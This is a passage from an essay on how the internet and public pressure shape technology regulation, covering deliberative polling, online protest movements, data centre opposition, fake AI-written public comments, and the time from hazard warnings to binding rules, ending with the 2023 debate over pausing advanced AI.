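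Fishkin's team repeated the exercise online in 2021 with nearly 1,000 people, who discussed climate policy in small video groups with automated moderation. Democrats and Republicans again moved closer on many proposals. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from mixed groups, balanced information and fair turns to speak, and video calls can preserve much of it. The internet mainly lowers the cost, because nobody has to travel and 44 groups can meet at the same time without 44 trained facilitators. The Snohomish assembly managed without these savings, recruiting by post, meeting in a classroom and using phones to vote.

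Consulting more people doesn't correct for differences in who chooses to respond. This weakens the Carnegie Endowment's (2026) argument that AI summaries can overcome the limited representativeness of assemblies with only tens or hundreds of members. Suppose 30% of a population wants to ban a technology, and these people are three times as likely as everyone else to answer an open consultation. They will make up 56% of the respondents, whether a thousand people answer or a million. A lottery with follow-up invitations and payment reduces this bias but can't remove it, since people can still decline.

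Landemore has also proposed reaching people through AI companies' products. She writes in Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* that OpenAI, Google and Meta each have roughly a billion monthly users, and that no government or broadcaster has ever had such direct two-way contact with so many people. The companies' models could ask users in their own languages what they want from AI, and then ask follow-up questions.

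This would be a very good way to collect ideas, but it would need further safeguards before being used to make decisions. The companies would be running a consultation about their own regulation, and one model's wording could skew hundreds of millions of answers in the same direction. Independent researchers would need to write the questions, test different wordings on random groups of users and publish the results. A separate assembly chosen by lot could then weigh the answers, provided a government had agreed beforehand to respond.

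## Turning online attention into political pressure

Few governments promise to respond to the public, so people who want a technology restricted usually have to pressure officials to act by threatening to vote them out at the next election, suing them or holding mass protests. The internet has made the early part of this work much easier. A resident who hears about a planned chemical plant can post the planning documents, gather neighbours in an online group and fill the next council meeting within a week.

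### Movements that grow before they organize

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci (2017), in *Twitter and Tear Gas*, argues that this speed has a drawback. The blog Inkdroid (2017) notes in a post on the book that planning the American civil rights movement took over a decade. People who spent those years arranging car pools and raising bail money also learned to make decisions together and settle quarrels. A movement that gathers through a hashtag skips that training. In a passage that Schneier (2017) quotes in *Book Review*, Tufekci compares such movements to inexperienced climbers on Everest, who get high up the mountain because Sherpas carry their supplies and lay their ropes, but can't cope when something goes wrong.

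One result is what Tufekci calls a "tactical freeze", in which a movement keeps repeating the tactic that first brought it together. Another is that nobody has the authority to bargain for the movement. In June 2013, after two weeks of protest over plans to build on Gezi Park in Istanbul, Turkey's prime minister offered to let the courts and a referendum decide the park's future. The occupiers debated the offer in open forums but had no agreed way to answer it, and police cleared the park within two days.

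A large protest has also become weaker evidence of a movement's strength. When a quarter of a million people marched on Washington in 1963, politicians could infer that the organizers were able to draw on churches, unions, buses and money, and could do so again at an election. A protest of the same size organized online in a week gives politicians less reason to worry.

Tufekci's evidence comes mainly from case studies. Some movements do organize after they grow. For example, many local groups that formed around the Women's March of January 2017 went on to campaign in the 2018 midterm elections. Even the Gezi Park movement, which couldn't bargain, may have helped to stop the park's redevelopment, since it is still a park.

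### Why fewer uprisings succeed

The best-known figures on whether mass protest still works come from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. They cover campaigns of at least 1,000 participants to overthrow a national government or win territorial independence. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* counts 325 such campaigns since 1900 that relied overwhelmingly on nonviolent methods and 303 that involved organized armed resistance. Chenoweth considers a campaign successful if it achieved its goal within about a year of its peak, at least partly through its own efforts.

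Nonviolent campaigns succeeded more than 40% of the time in every decade from the 1960s to the 2000s. Their success rate peaked in the 1990s at around 70%, according to Sojourners' *Why Today's Protests Are Easier to Start…and Less Successful*. Peace Magazine reports that the rate has been below 34% since 2010, while the rate for armed campaigns has been only 8%.

The timing fits Tufekci's argument, but it also fits other explanations. According to Waging Nonviolence (2017), Chenoweth suggests that governments have learned to keep elites loyal, infiltrate movements and present themselves as legitimate. More of the recent campaigns also have fringes that fight the police. Campaigns have become smaller too, with average peak participation falling from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% in the 2010s. Greater brutality is a less convincing explanation because mass killings of nonviolent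 protesters have become rarer. However, Peace Science Digest reports that 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 met some lethal violence, compared with 80% before.

Armed rebellions, which don't depend on social media, also became much less successful. A good part of the decline is therefore probably due to something that affects both kinds of campaign, such as more skilful governments. The internet may have helped those governments, since police can read an activist's posts as easily as supporters can.

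The internet could lower the success rate of campaigns and still increase the number that succeed. Suppose a country's opposition once launched 20 well-prepared campaigns, and 12 of them (60%) succeeded. Easier communication then allows another 30 hasty campaigns, of which 15% succeed. The success rate falls to 33%, but the number of successes rises to 16 or 17. The 2010s did have a record number of nonviolent campaigns, but Chenoweth points out that their steep rise began before the internet.

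These percentages can't predict how a campaign about technology will fare. A council that refuses a building permit loses some tax revenue, which is far less than a dictator may lose by falling from power. Campaigners in a democracy can also vote officials out and seldom risk being shot. Tufekci's points about bargaining and persistence apply better, because agreeing on the text of a safety rule requires someone who can accept a compromise on the movement's behalf.

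### The 2012 blackout

In 2011 members of the US Congress introduced two bills against online piracy, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the Protect IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate. The bills would have let courts order internet providers to block foreign sites accused of piracy, and payment companies to stop serving them. Opponents warned that this would lead to censorship and damage the system that directs users to websites.

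On 18 January 2012, Wikipedia hid its English articles for 24 hours to protest two online piracy bills in Congress, and thousands of other sites joined in. Some eight million people used Wikipedia's page to look up their representatives. According to the news organization ProPublica, the number of supporters in Congress fell from 80 to 65 in a day, while the number of opponents rose from 31 to 101. Two days later, the lawmakers leading the effort in each chamber postponed the bills, and neither came to a vote.

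The blackout was less sudden than it looks, because digital rights groups had campaigned for months and a senator had been holding up PIPA since May. The companies that opposed the bills also owned some of the most visited pages in the world, such as Google's home page, and could use them to protest, an unusual advantage that people worried about a pesticide, for example, don't have.

The coalition had much less success passing legislation. A milder piracy bill that many of its members preferred never reached a vote. In 2020 Congress used a spending bill thousands of pages long to make large-scale illegal streaming a felony, an idea from SOPA.

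### Local campaigns against data centres

Opposition to AI data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, has lasted longer and depends much less on big websites. Two organizations publish running counts of it.

| Period | Counted by | What they counted | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 48 | $156 billion |
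| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

The last row isn't comparable with the others because Relae, a climate consultancy formerly called Carbon Direct, left out projects that were only delayed. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Relae counted 16 cancellations, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

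Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, compiles its list of data center projects from local news, government filings, petitions and social media. Its report *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* classes a project as blocked if officials refuse a permit or the developer withdraws in response to opposition. A delayed project has missed its timetable, but the developer is still seeking approval. Data Center Watch's analysts warn that power supply, finance and regulation also hold projects up, so some failures attributed to opposition may have had other causes.

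The dollar figures overstate what opponents achieved. One proposal in Arizona accounted for $14 billion of the $18 billion in that first list of blocked projects, and its developer announced a similar project nearby three months later. Opponents also tend to win before construction starts, so most of the money is planned spending that can go elsewhere. Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot* quotes a professor who says that developers facing organized resistance relocate instead of giving up.

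The data centre industry has kept growing. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports record construction in the first half of 2026. According to Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'*, opponents were contesting 99 of 770 planned projects, and about 40% of projects that face sustained opposition are cancelled. If that rate applied to all 99, about 5% of the planned projects would be cancelled. Some projects go ahead despite a defeat. In Saline, Michigan, builders started work on a $16 billion data centre weeks after residents voted against it (Fortune, 2026).

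The campaigns have nevertheless avoided several of the weaknesses Tufekci describes. Many begin as Facebook groups and petitions, but their members live near the site and can vote in local elections. In Warrenton, Virginia, voters removed every council member who had supported an Amazon data centre. Northern Virginia also has a coalition of 41 organizations, some with paid staff and the money to sue. The issue has not yet split along party lines. In Data Center Watch's early review, 55% of the politicians who publicly opposed large projects were Republicans and 45% were Democrats.

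By mid-2026, 843 groups in 49 states opposed data centers, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), up from 142 groups in 24 states in spring 2025. Some of the increase is probably due to better searching for groups. The internet has almost certainly helped groups copy one another's tactics, though residents blocked many incinerators and nuclear plants before they had internet access.

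The success of local campaigns against data centres has depended on where people live. Gutierrez (2026), in *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, examined 46 projects that local opposition had stopped or stalled since January 2024. The surrounding communities were close to the American average, though slightly whiter and with somewhat higher incomes. Almost none of the projects were in poorer communities or those with more non-white residents. If developers relocate after a defeat, successful campaigns may push some data centres towards the people least able to resist them.

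Residents' complaints about data centers concern electricity bills, water, noise and secret negotiations much more than what the AI models inside might do. Residents can't see whether a model helps someone design a weapon the way they can see a substation from their kitchen window. Campaigns to pause or ban advanced AI itself have to create pressure over a danger that few people have experienced.

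### Why stopping is easier than building

A bill must pass every stage to become law, so its opponents need to win only once. Suppose a bill must clear six stages, including committees, votes in both chambers and the president's signature, and has an 80% chance at each. Its chance of becoming law is about 26% (0.8^6). A campaign that makes one stage certain raises that to about 33%, while a campaign that cuts one stage from 80% to 20% lowers it to about 7%.

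Opponents also don't have to agree on a reason. A conservative who dislikes tax breaks and an environmentalist who worries about rivers can both vote against a data centre, but they would have to bargain over a rule on who pays for the power lines. Bargaining gets harder when people stop making specific complaints. *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local governments from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a recent shift from objections about noise and distance to blanket opposition.

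The votes on data centres follow this pattern. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that 41 local measures on data centres appeared on ballots in ten states in November 2026, and that all but one went against the industry. A state moratorium (a temporary ban) usually has to pass as a law, so its supporters have to overcome all the obstacles to legislation. Lawmakers in 14 states had proposed one by July, but only Maine's legislature had passed one, an 18-month pause, which the governor vetoed.

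On 14 July, New York's governor bypassed the legislature and issued an executive order halting, for up to a year, new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) describes the order as part of a wider package on grid costs and tax breaks. A pause like this is a sensible answer to the Collingridge dilemma because officials can study the effects before the buildings exist, but it only helps if they write the rules before it expires.

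Many of the groups behind the 2012 blackout later pushed for lasting rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block, slow down or charge extra for particular websites. After nearly four million people sent comments, the Federal Communications Commission adopted strong rules in 2015. A new majority on the commission repealed them in 2017, another restored them in 2024, and a court struck them down in January 2025.

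### Fake comments on net neutrality

In the US, federal agencies write most of the detailed rules. An agency normally publishes a proposal and invites written comments from anyone, often for 30 to 60 days. It must consider the comments and answer the significant points when it issues the final rule. A court can overturn the rule if the agency ignores an important one. The agency doesn't count comments as votes, so one letter with new test results may matter more than a million comments repeating a slogan.

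Campaigns still try to impress agencies and politicians with numbers. The New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments the FCC received on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules were fake (Arbel, 2021). The broadband industry funded a $4.2 million campaign for repeal, which hired marketing firms to recruit supporters with gift cards and prize draws. Nearly all of the firms instead invented the responses, about 8.5 million in total (Common Dreams, 2021). Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, though the companies had ignored warning signs (Next TV, *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*).

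The other side had slightly more fake comments, about 9.3 million. One college student in California apparently submitted 7.7 million of them, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

The fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome, since the FCC's chairman had opposed the 2015 rules from the start. Ryan Singel of Stanford identified about 800,000 comments that looked individually written, and 99.7% of them opposed the repeal, but the commission still approved it by three votes to two.

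### Comments written by AI

Most of the 2017 fakes were easy to group because they reused the same sentences, but language models can word each comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early model to write 1,001 comments and submitted them to a federal consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments it received, and he then withdrew them. Volunteers who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance.

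In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, a regional agency in California, voted seven to five to reject proposed rules that would have gradually moved households from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The agency had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI tools for advocacy campaigns. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that staff had contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and that at least three denied having written. These denials don't establish how many of the comments were false, or whether the comments changed any board member's vote.

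AI can also help real people take part. Objector, a British service that The Guardian described in November 2025, charges £45 to search a planning application for grounds to object and draft a letter. This helps residents who have a valid complaint but no lawyer. But a planning office that used to receive ten detailed objections may now receive several hundred, some of which cite policies or past decisions that don't exist.

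### What agencies can do about volume

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended in 2021 that agencies use software to group duplicate comments and let people disown comments sent in their names. Agencies now have to group comments by argument instead of wording, a task language models do fairly well. An official could then read one summary of 5,000 letters about cost, along with the few letters that contain new evidence.

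An agency could detect large frauds cheaply by asking a random sample of senders whether they wrote their comments. If 400 reply and 80 say they didn't, about 20% of the comments are probably false, give or take four percentage points. The estimate is unreliable if most people don't reply, but an agency that gets many denials could disregard the whole campaign.

To find out what the public thinks, an agency can survey a random sample of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. If the question involves difficult trade-offs, it can convene a citizens' assembly instead.

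Agencies must still answer significant points. If a company used AI to produce 5,000 different technical objections, and agency staff needed half an hour for each, the work would take 2,500 hours, more than a year for one person. This would delay the rule even if every objection failed. Agencies can publish one reply to each group of similar objections, but a court may still ask whether they missed a significant one.

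Requiring proof of identity would stop many false comments, but it would also deter a factory nurse who wants to report an illness without losing her job. An agency could instead verify names only when a campaign cites its numbers as evidence of support, and accept anonymous evidence that agency scientists can check.

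## From warning to binding rule

Even after a well-run consultation, a technology stays unrestricted until a government adopts a binding rule. One measure of this delay is the number of years from the first credible published warning to the first binding rule in a major jurisdiction. A warning counts as credible if someone with relevant expertise gave evidence or a mechanism that others could check. A rule counts as binding if breaking it can lead to a fine, imprisonment, or the loss of a licence or grant. The count ends when a government adopts the rule, even if it takes effect later. A major jurisdiction is the European Union or a country with a large share of the technology's makers or users.

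### Ten hazards

| Hazard | First warning | First binding rule | Years | Years with another reasonable date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the internet** | | | | |
| Thalidomide | November 1961, birth defects in Germany | October 1962, US drug law | 0.9 | 1.8, from a report of nerve damage in December 1960 |
| Recombinant DNA | September 1973, scientists' letter in *Science* | Mid-1976, US guidelines (*funded researchers only*) | 2.8 | About 5, to British rules for all laboratories |
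| CFCs | June 1974, paper on the ozone layer | March 1978, US ban on most CFC sprays | 3.7 | 13, to the Montreal Protocol |
| Leaded petrol | April 1925, a Yale physiologist's warning | August 1971, West German limit | 46 | 5.9, from Clair Patterson's 1965 paper |
| Asbestos | 1898, British factory inspector's report | 1931, British dust rules | 33 | 101, to Britain's full ban |
| **After the internet** | | | | |
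| Tracking of web users | February 1996, press report on cookies | July 2002, EU directive | 6.4 | 20, to the EU's general data protection law |
| Social media and children's mental health | April 2011, US paediatricians' report | October 2020, Chinese law on minors | 9.5 | 13, to Britain's Online Safety Act |
| Heritable gene editing with CRISPR | March 2015, scientists' articles | December 2015, US budget clause | 0.8 | 5.8, to China's criminal ban |
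| Biased AI decisions about people | May 2016, study of software that rates defendants | June 2024, EU AI Act | 8.1 | 36, from a 1988 inquiry into a medical school's admissions program |
| Mirror life | December 2024, scientists' article | July 2026, US policy (*funded researchers only*) | 1.6 | 34, from a 1992 warning |

The median delay rose from 3.7 years in the older cases to 6.4 in the newer ones, which suggests that rules have become slower, but the mean fell from 17.3 years to 5.3, which suggests they have become faster. Leaded petrol and asbestos account for most of the older mean. No hazard from the internet era could show so long a delay yet, because a warning published in 1996 has had only 30 years to produce a rule. Hazards that governments are still ignoring would also be missing from a list like this one, where nine of the ten hazards have a rule that binds at least some private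 companies or laboratories, either without exception or through their funding.

The choice of dates affects the result even more than the choice of average. Taking the longer figure for each older case and the shorter figure for each newer one makes the median fall from 13 years to 6.4. The opposite choices make it rise from 3.7 years to 20. Both sets of dates are defensible. Patterson's measurements in 1965 were much better evidence about lead than anyone had in 1925. Britain's 1931 rules on asbestos covered only factories that processed the fibre, so they left out most of the builders and shipyard workers who later fell ill.

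Which rule came first is often debatable. Germany outlawed changes to the human germ line in 1990, long before CRISPR made them easy, so for germ-line editing the table includes only rules that followed the 2015 warnings. The EU's 1995 data protection directive already limited fully automated decisions, and China regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021 and generative AI in 2023, before the EU passed its broader AI law.

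The ten cases show that governments could act within a year when news travelled by newspaper and telephone, and could still take most of a decade once internet use was widespread. Because the cases were chosen, they can't show whether the typical delay grew or shrank.

### What sets the pace

Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, left about 10,000 babies with severe birth defects, often shortened arms and legs. Anyone could see the harm in a photograph. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration, had been refusing to approve the drug since 1960 because the safety data were poor. Congress was already considering a bill to tighten drug law. After The Washington Post told Kelsey's story in July 1962, Congress strengthened the bill and passed it within three months, requiring companies to prove that new drugs work. The internet might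 have shortened the eight months between the German warning and that story, but it could not have provided Kelsey's expertise or the bill Congress was already considering.

The harm from leaded petrol was almost invisible by comparison. Yandell Henderson of Yale predicted in 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly every car would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed. He was describing the Collingridge dilemma, which Collingridge set out in 1980. Several American cities had banned the fuel after refinery workers died in 1924, but a government committee found no grounds for a national ban, and sales resumed.

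An industry with few producers is usually easier to regulate, because officials can bargain with them and check what they do. But a concentrated industry can also organize against a rule more easily than a scattered one. Only one company, Ethyl, sold the lead additive in the United States, and its small circle of owners and suppliers paid for much of the research on the additive's safety for four decades. The balance changed in the 1970s partly because American carmakers began fitting catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so a powerful industry now needed unleaded fuel.

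CFCs, the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, show how much substitutes matter. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that the gases would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Spray makers could switch to other propellants cheaply, and the United States banned most CFC sprays within four years. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and air conditioners, and a 1985 treaty on the ozone layer set no limits on them. That May, British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, endorsed international limits. It expected it could sell alternatives if regulation created a market for them.

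In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Poorer countries got ten more years, and members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. The treaty also let members tighten the schedule for substances it already covered without ratifying a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries up to 1996. Allowing such changes is one of the better answers to the pacing problem, because negotiators could start with an imperfect rule and improve it as new evidence and substitutes became available.

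Procedural requirements can also undo a finished rule. The US Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, after ten years of work, but a court overturned most of the ban in 1991 because the agency had not shown that the ban was the least burdensome option. In 2024, the agency banned the last type of asbestos still in use, under a law that Congress had since rewritten.

Lobbying delays rules too, and the internet has helped both the lobbyists and the people who watch them. Members of the European Parliament proposed nearly 4,000 amendments to the EU's general data protection law, which took four years to pass. In 2013 a group of volunteers put the amendments online next to companies' lobbying papers and showed that members had copied some passages word for word. Agre's theory predicts that the internet will amplify both sides in this way.

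Lawmakers also need someone to tell them which technical arguments are sound. From 1972 the US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, whose staff of about 140 wrote some 750 studies on subjects from acid rain to genetic screening. A new Republican majority stopped its funding, and the office closed in September 1995, just as the web was reaching the public. The office advised Congress but didn't write rules, so nobody can say how many laws its closure delayed. The closure does make it harder to judge the internet's effect by comparing Congress before and after 1995. If Congress has handled technology worse since then, the loss of its advisers could be part of the reason.

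### Children and social media

In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics warned about online bullying and what it called "Facebook depression", but also described benefits of social media for children. The evidence has been in dispute since. Many studies find only small average links between social media use and poor mental health, though averages can hide serious harm to a vulnerable minority. A legislator in 2012 could reasonably have waited for better research.

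The internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 made waiting harder to defend, because they showed that the company's own researchers had been worried about Instagram's effect on some teenage girls. China had already passed a law in 2020 barring online products that induce addiction in minors and requiring social media, gaming and video companies to offer limits on children's time and spending. A 2018 EU directive required video platforms to protect children from harmful content, but it did little to address design that keeps them scrolling.

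Britain's Online Safety Act followed the death in 2017 of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen a large amount of material about suicide and self-harm online. The government published its plans in 2019 and the act became law in October 2023, but the main duties to protect children did not apply until July 2025, after the regulator had written detailed codes.

Australia moved much faster. In November 2024 its parliament passed a law requiring platforms to keep people under 16 from holding accounts, about a week after the government introduced the bill. A Senate committee gave the public roughly one day to comment and received about 15,000 submissions. The law took effect in December 2025, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. The committee couldn't have read 15,000 submissions properly in the few days it had, so the speed came partly from skipping deliberation.

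In July 2024, the US Senate voted 91 to 3 for a bill requiring platforms to reduce harm to children. Despite support from both parties, House leaders, who decide which bills reach the floor, did not bring it to a vote before the session ended.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal would ban a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, and require openness about others, such as chatbots. Both the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, had to agree to it. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal, and lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. The two institutions reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after it was proposed.

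When the law entered into force, it started a series of later deadlines, some of which have since moved. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on unacceptable uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
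| High-risk uses such as hiring and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Bans added in 2026 | None | December 2026 |

The main cause of the delay was that the technical standards were late. The Act states its requirements in general terms, for example that a high-risk system must be accurate and robust. Industry standards are supposed to turn these terms into tests, and a company that meets the standards can presume that it complies with the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's two main standards bodies to write them by April 2025. According to the European Parliament timeline, the bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on how companies manage quality, came out in October 2026, two months after the high-risk rules were originally due to apply.

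The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. Parliament approved it in June 2026, and the Council gave its final approval that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Changing the deadlines took about seven months, compared with 39 for the original law. Agreeing on a delay is easier than agreeing on a rule, and lawmakers also had to act before the old deadline, which was only weeks away.

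Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" with the changes. Someone who thinks the Act is too weak could also make the second criticism. If the remaining standards are late again, companies will face the same uncertainty in December 2027.

The omnibus also tightened the law in one place. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes new restrictions, in effect from 2 December 2026, on AI that makes sexual deepfakes of people without their consent or sexual images of children. The first warning had come years earlier, in 2019, when journalists exposed an app that "undressed" women in photographs. But once there were many victims and a suitable bill was already under consideration, lawmakers added the ban within months, much as Congress had used the stalled drug bill in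 1962.

The 8.1 years in the table run to the Act's signing. Counting until the rules on hiring and policing apply gives 11.6 years.

### Asilomar and mirror life

Biologists have asked several times for limits on their own work before anyone was known to have been hurt, as they did over heritable gene editing in 2015. The best-known request concerned recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford was preparing to join genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters to bacterial genes. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object. The worry was that such genes could end up in *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut.

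A public letter from scientists followed in September 1973. In July 1974 Berg and colleagues called for a pause on the riskiest experiments. Laboratories everywhere observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume work under strict conditions, though four or five voted against. The next day, a committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted their statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

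The full guidelines of 1976 matched precautions to risk. They set four levels of physical protection for laboratories, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and protective clothing. Researchers could also use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could enforce the guidelines by withholding money, since it funded the vast majority of the research. But the guidelines did not apply to industry, as The Press' *One city's concern* (1977) noted in its report on the dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

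In Cambridge, the home of Harvard and MIT, a citizens' review board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for 25 more. It recommended slightly stricter conditions than the NIH's, and the city council made nearly all of them law in February 1977, one month after receiving the report, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The biotechnology industry still grew up in the city. In MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, the historian Robin Scheffler adds that industry groups and property developers later asked other towns for similar rules. Companies may have preferred a known local rule to a new dispute over each laboratory.

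Safety was not the scientists' only motive at Asilomar. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later recollection that researchers feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions". The NIH began relaxing the guidelines at the end of 1978, as experience showed that the danger was small.

A more recent request concerns mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognize it, and the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might not be able to attack it, so it could spread largely unchecked through people, crops and wild species. In December 2024 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create one unless new evidence shows it would be safe. According to Asimov Press'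 *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the scientists included two Nobel laureates and several researchers who had earlier taken a government grant to work towards mirror cells.

Some experts doubt the danger. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with natural ones (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), the biochemist David Perrin points out that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should still work. Researchers can test both claims with mirror molecules, without making living organisms.

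The warning spread quickly. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) lists meetings in Paris, Manchester and the United States within about a year, pledges by several American funders not to support attempts to create mirror life, and a call from UNESCO's bioethics committee for a worldwide pause. No such pause existed by February 2026, although nobody was known to be trying to build a mirror organism.

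On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for research that makes dangerous biological agents more harmful, and a footnote counts creating mirror organisms as such research. Researchers who fail to recognize and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. According to another footnote, stopping those without federal funding would require a new law. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, noted in September that no government had yet passed a law against mirror life research.

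In the 1970s, it took 17 months to get from a public warning to a rule for funded researchers, if the interim rules count. For mirror life it took 19 months, so the internet doesn't seem to have saved any time. The American policy may not owe much to the mirror life warning. It carries out a presidential order of May 2025 on research that makes pathogens more dangerous, which had become a political cause because of the dispute over whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory.

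A funding rule also covers less than it did in 1976, when nearly all of this work depended on NIH funding. Companies and private donors now pay for a good deal of biology. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the same gap in another American policy, on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Governments can still ban mirror life before any company or army depends on it, an advantage over most of the hazards in the table, because its creation is probably years away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) puts it at 10 to 30 years. The useful products, such as mirror-molecule drugs that last longer in the body, don't require a living mirror cell.

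The hard part is deciding how far short of a mirror cell research should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that builds a cell's proteins, would make mirror drugs easier to produce but would also be a large step towards a mirror bacterium. Sebastian Oehm, who helped write one of the warnings, told BBC Science Focus that the limit should be set well short of the final danger, so that crossing it slightly would not be disastrous. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes voluntary commitments from scientists and funders first, then government regulation. That order worked for recombinant DNA, where early mistakes were survivable and the rules could loosen with experience, but nobody can safely gain that kind of experience with a mirror bacterium.

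### Has rule-making slowed down?

Statistics on whole sets of rules avoid the problem of choosing cases, but they give no clear answer. Many American lawyers believe that court challenges and required analyses have "ossified" rule-making, so that agencies can hardly finish any rules. Jason Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested this on thousands of federal rules, mostly from the 1980s to the mid-2000s. They found that agencies still issued many rules, usually fairly quickly, and that extra procedures did not generally slow them down.

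Most federal rules are minor, though, so the average can hide problems with the important ones. The US Government Accountability Office examined 58 significant workplace safety standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) completed between 1981 and 2010. They took more than seven years on average, and the slowest took 19. OSHA also finished far fewer of them in the 2000s than in either the 1980s or the 1990s.

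The US Congress passed more than 700 laws in 1987–88 and fewer than 300 in 2023–24. Congress now puts many subjects into a few very large bills, so the number of laws doesn't measure how fast it acts. One such bill in 2020, for example, included rules on illegal streaming. In the EU, the average law has taken very roughly 20 months to pass since the late 1990s, without a strong trend, and the AI Act took about twice as long.

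All these figures start when officials begin work on a rule or introduce a bill. They leave out the years between the first warning and then, which made up nearly all of the delay for leaded petrol. To measure those years fairly, researchers would have to pick hazards without knowing which ones led to rules. For example, they could take every chemical that an expert body had classed as a probable cause of cancer by a certain date and follow each one until a government restricted it, keeping any that remain unrestricted in the count.

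## What public debate has done to AI policy

Since March 2023, scientists, company heads and politicians have argued in public about whether AI systems could escape human control. The argument began years before anyone could point to a serious case. If governments are slow to regulate advanced AI, a lack of public discussion can't explain much of the delay. If open debate helps governments act early, the effect should show in AI policy.

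### Three public statements

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter to AI laboratories. The signatories wanted the laboratories to pause training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, signed the letter, as did Elon Musk, who announced a new AI company within four months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no major laboratory paused and no government imposed a moratorium.

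Italy blocked ChatGPT nine days after the letter, but for other reasons. Its data protection authority acted under existing privacy law after a bug exposed some users' data. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, with new privacy notices and an age check.

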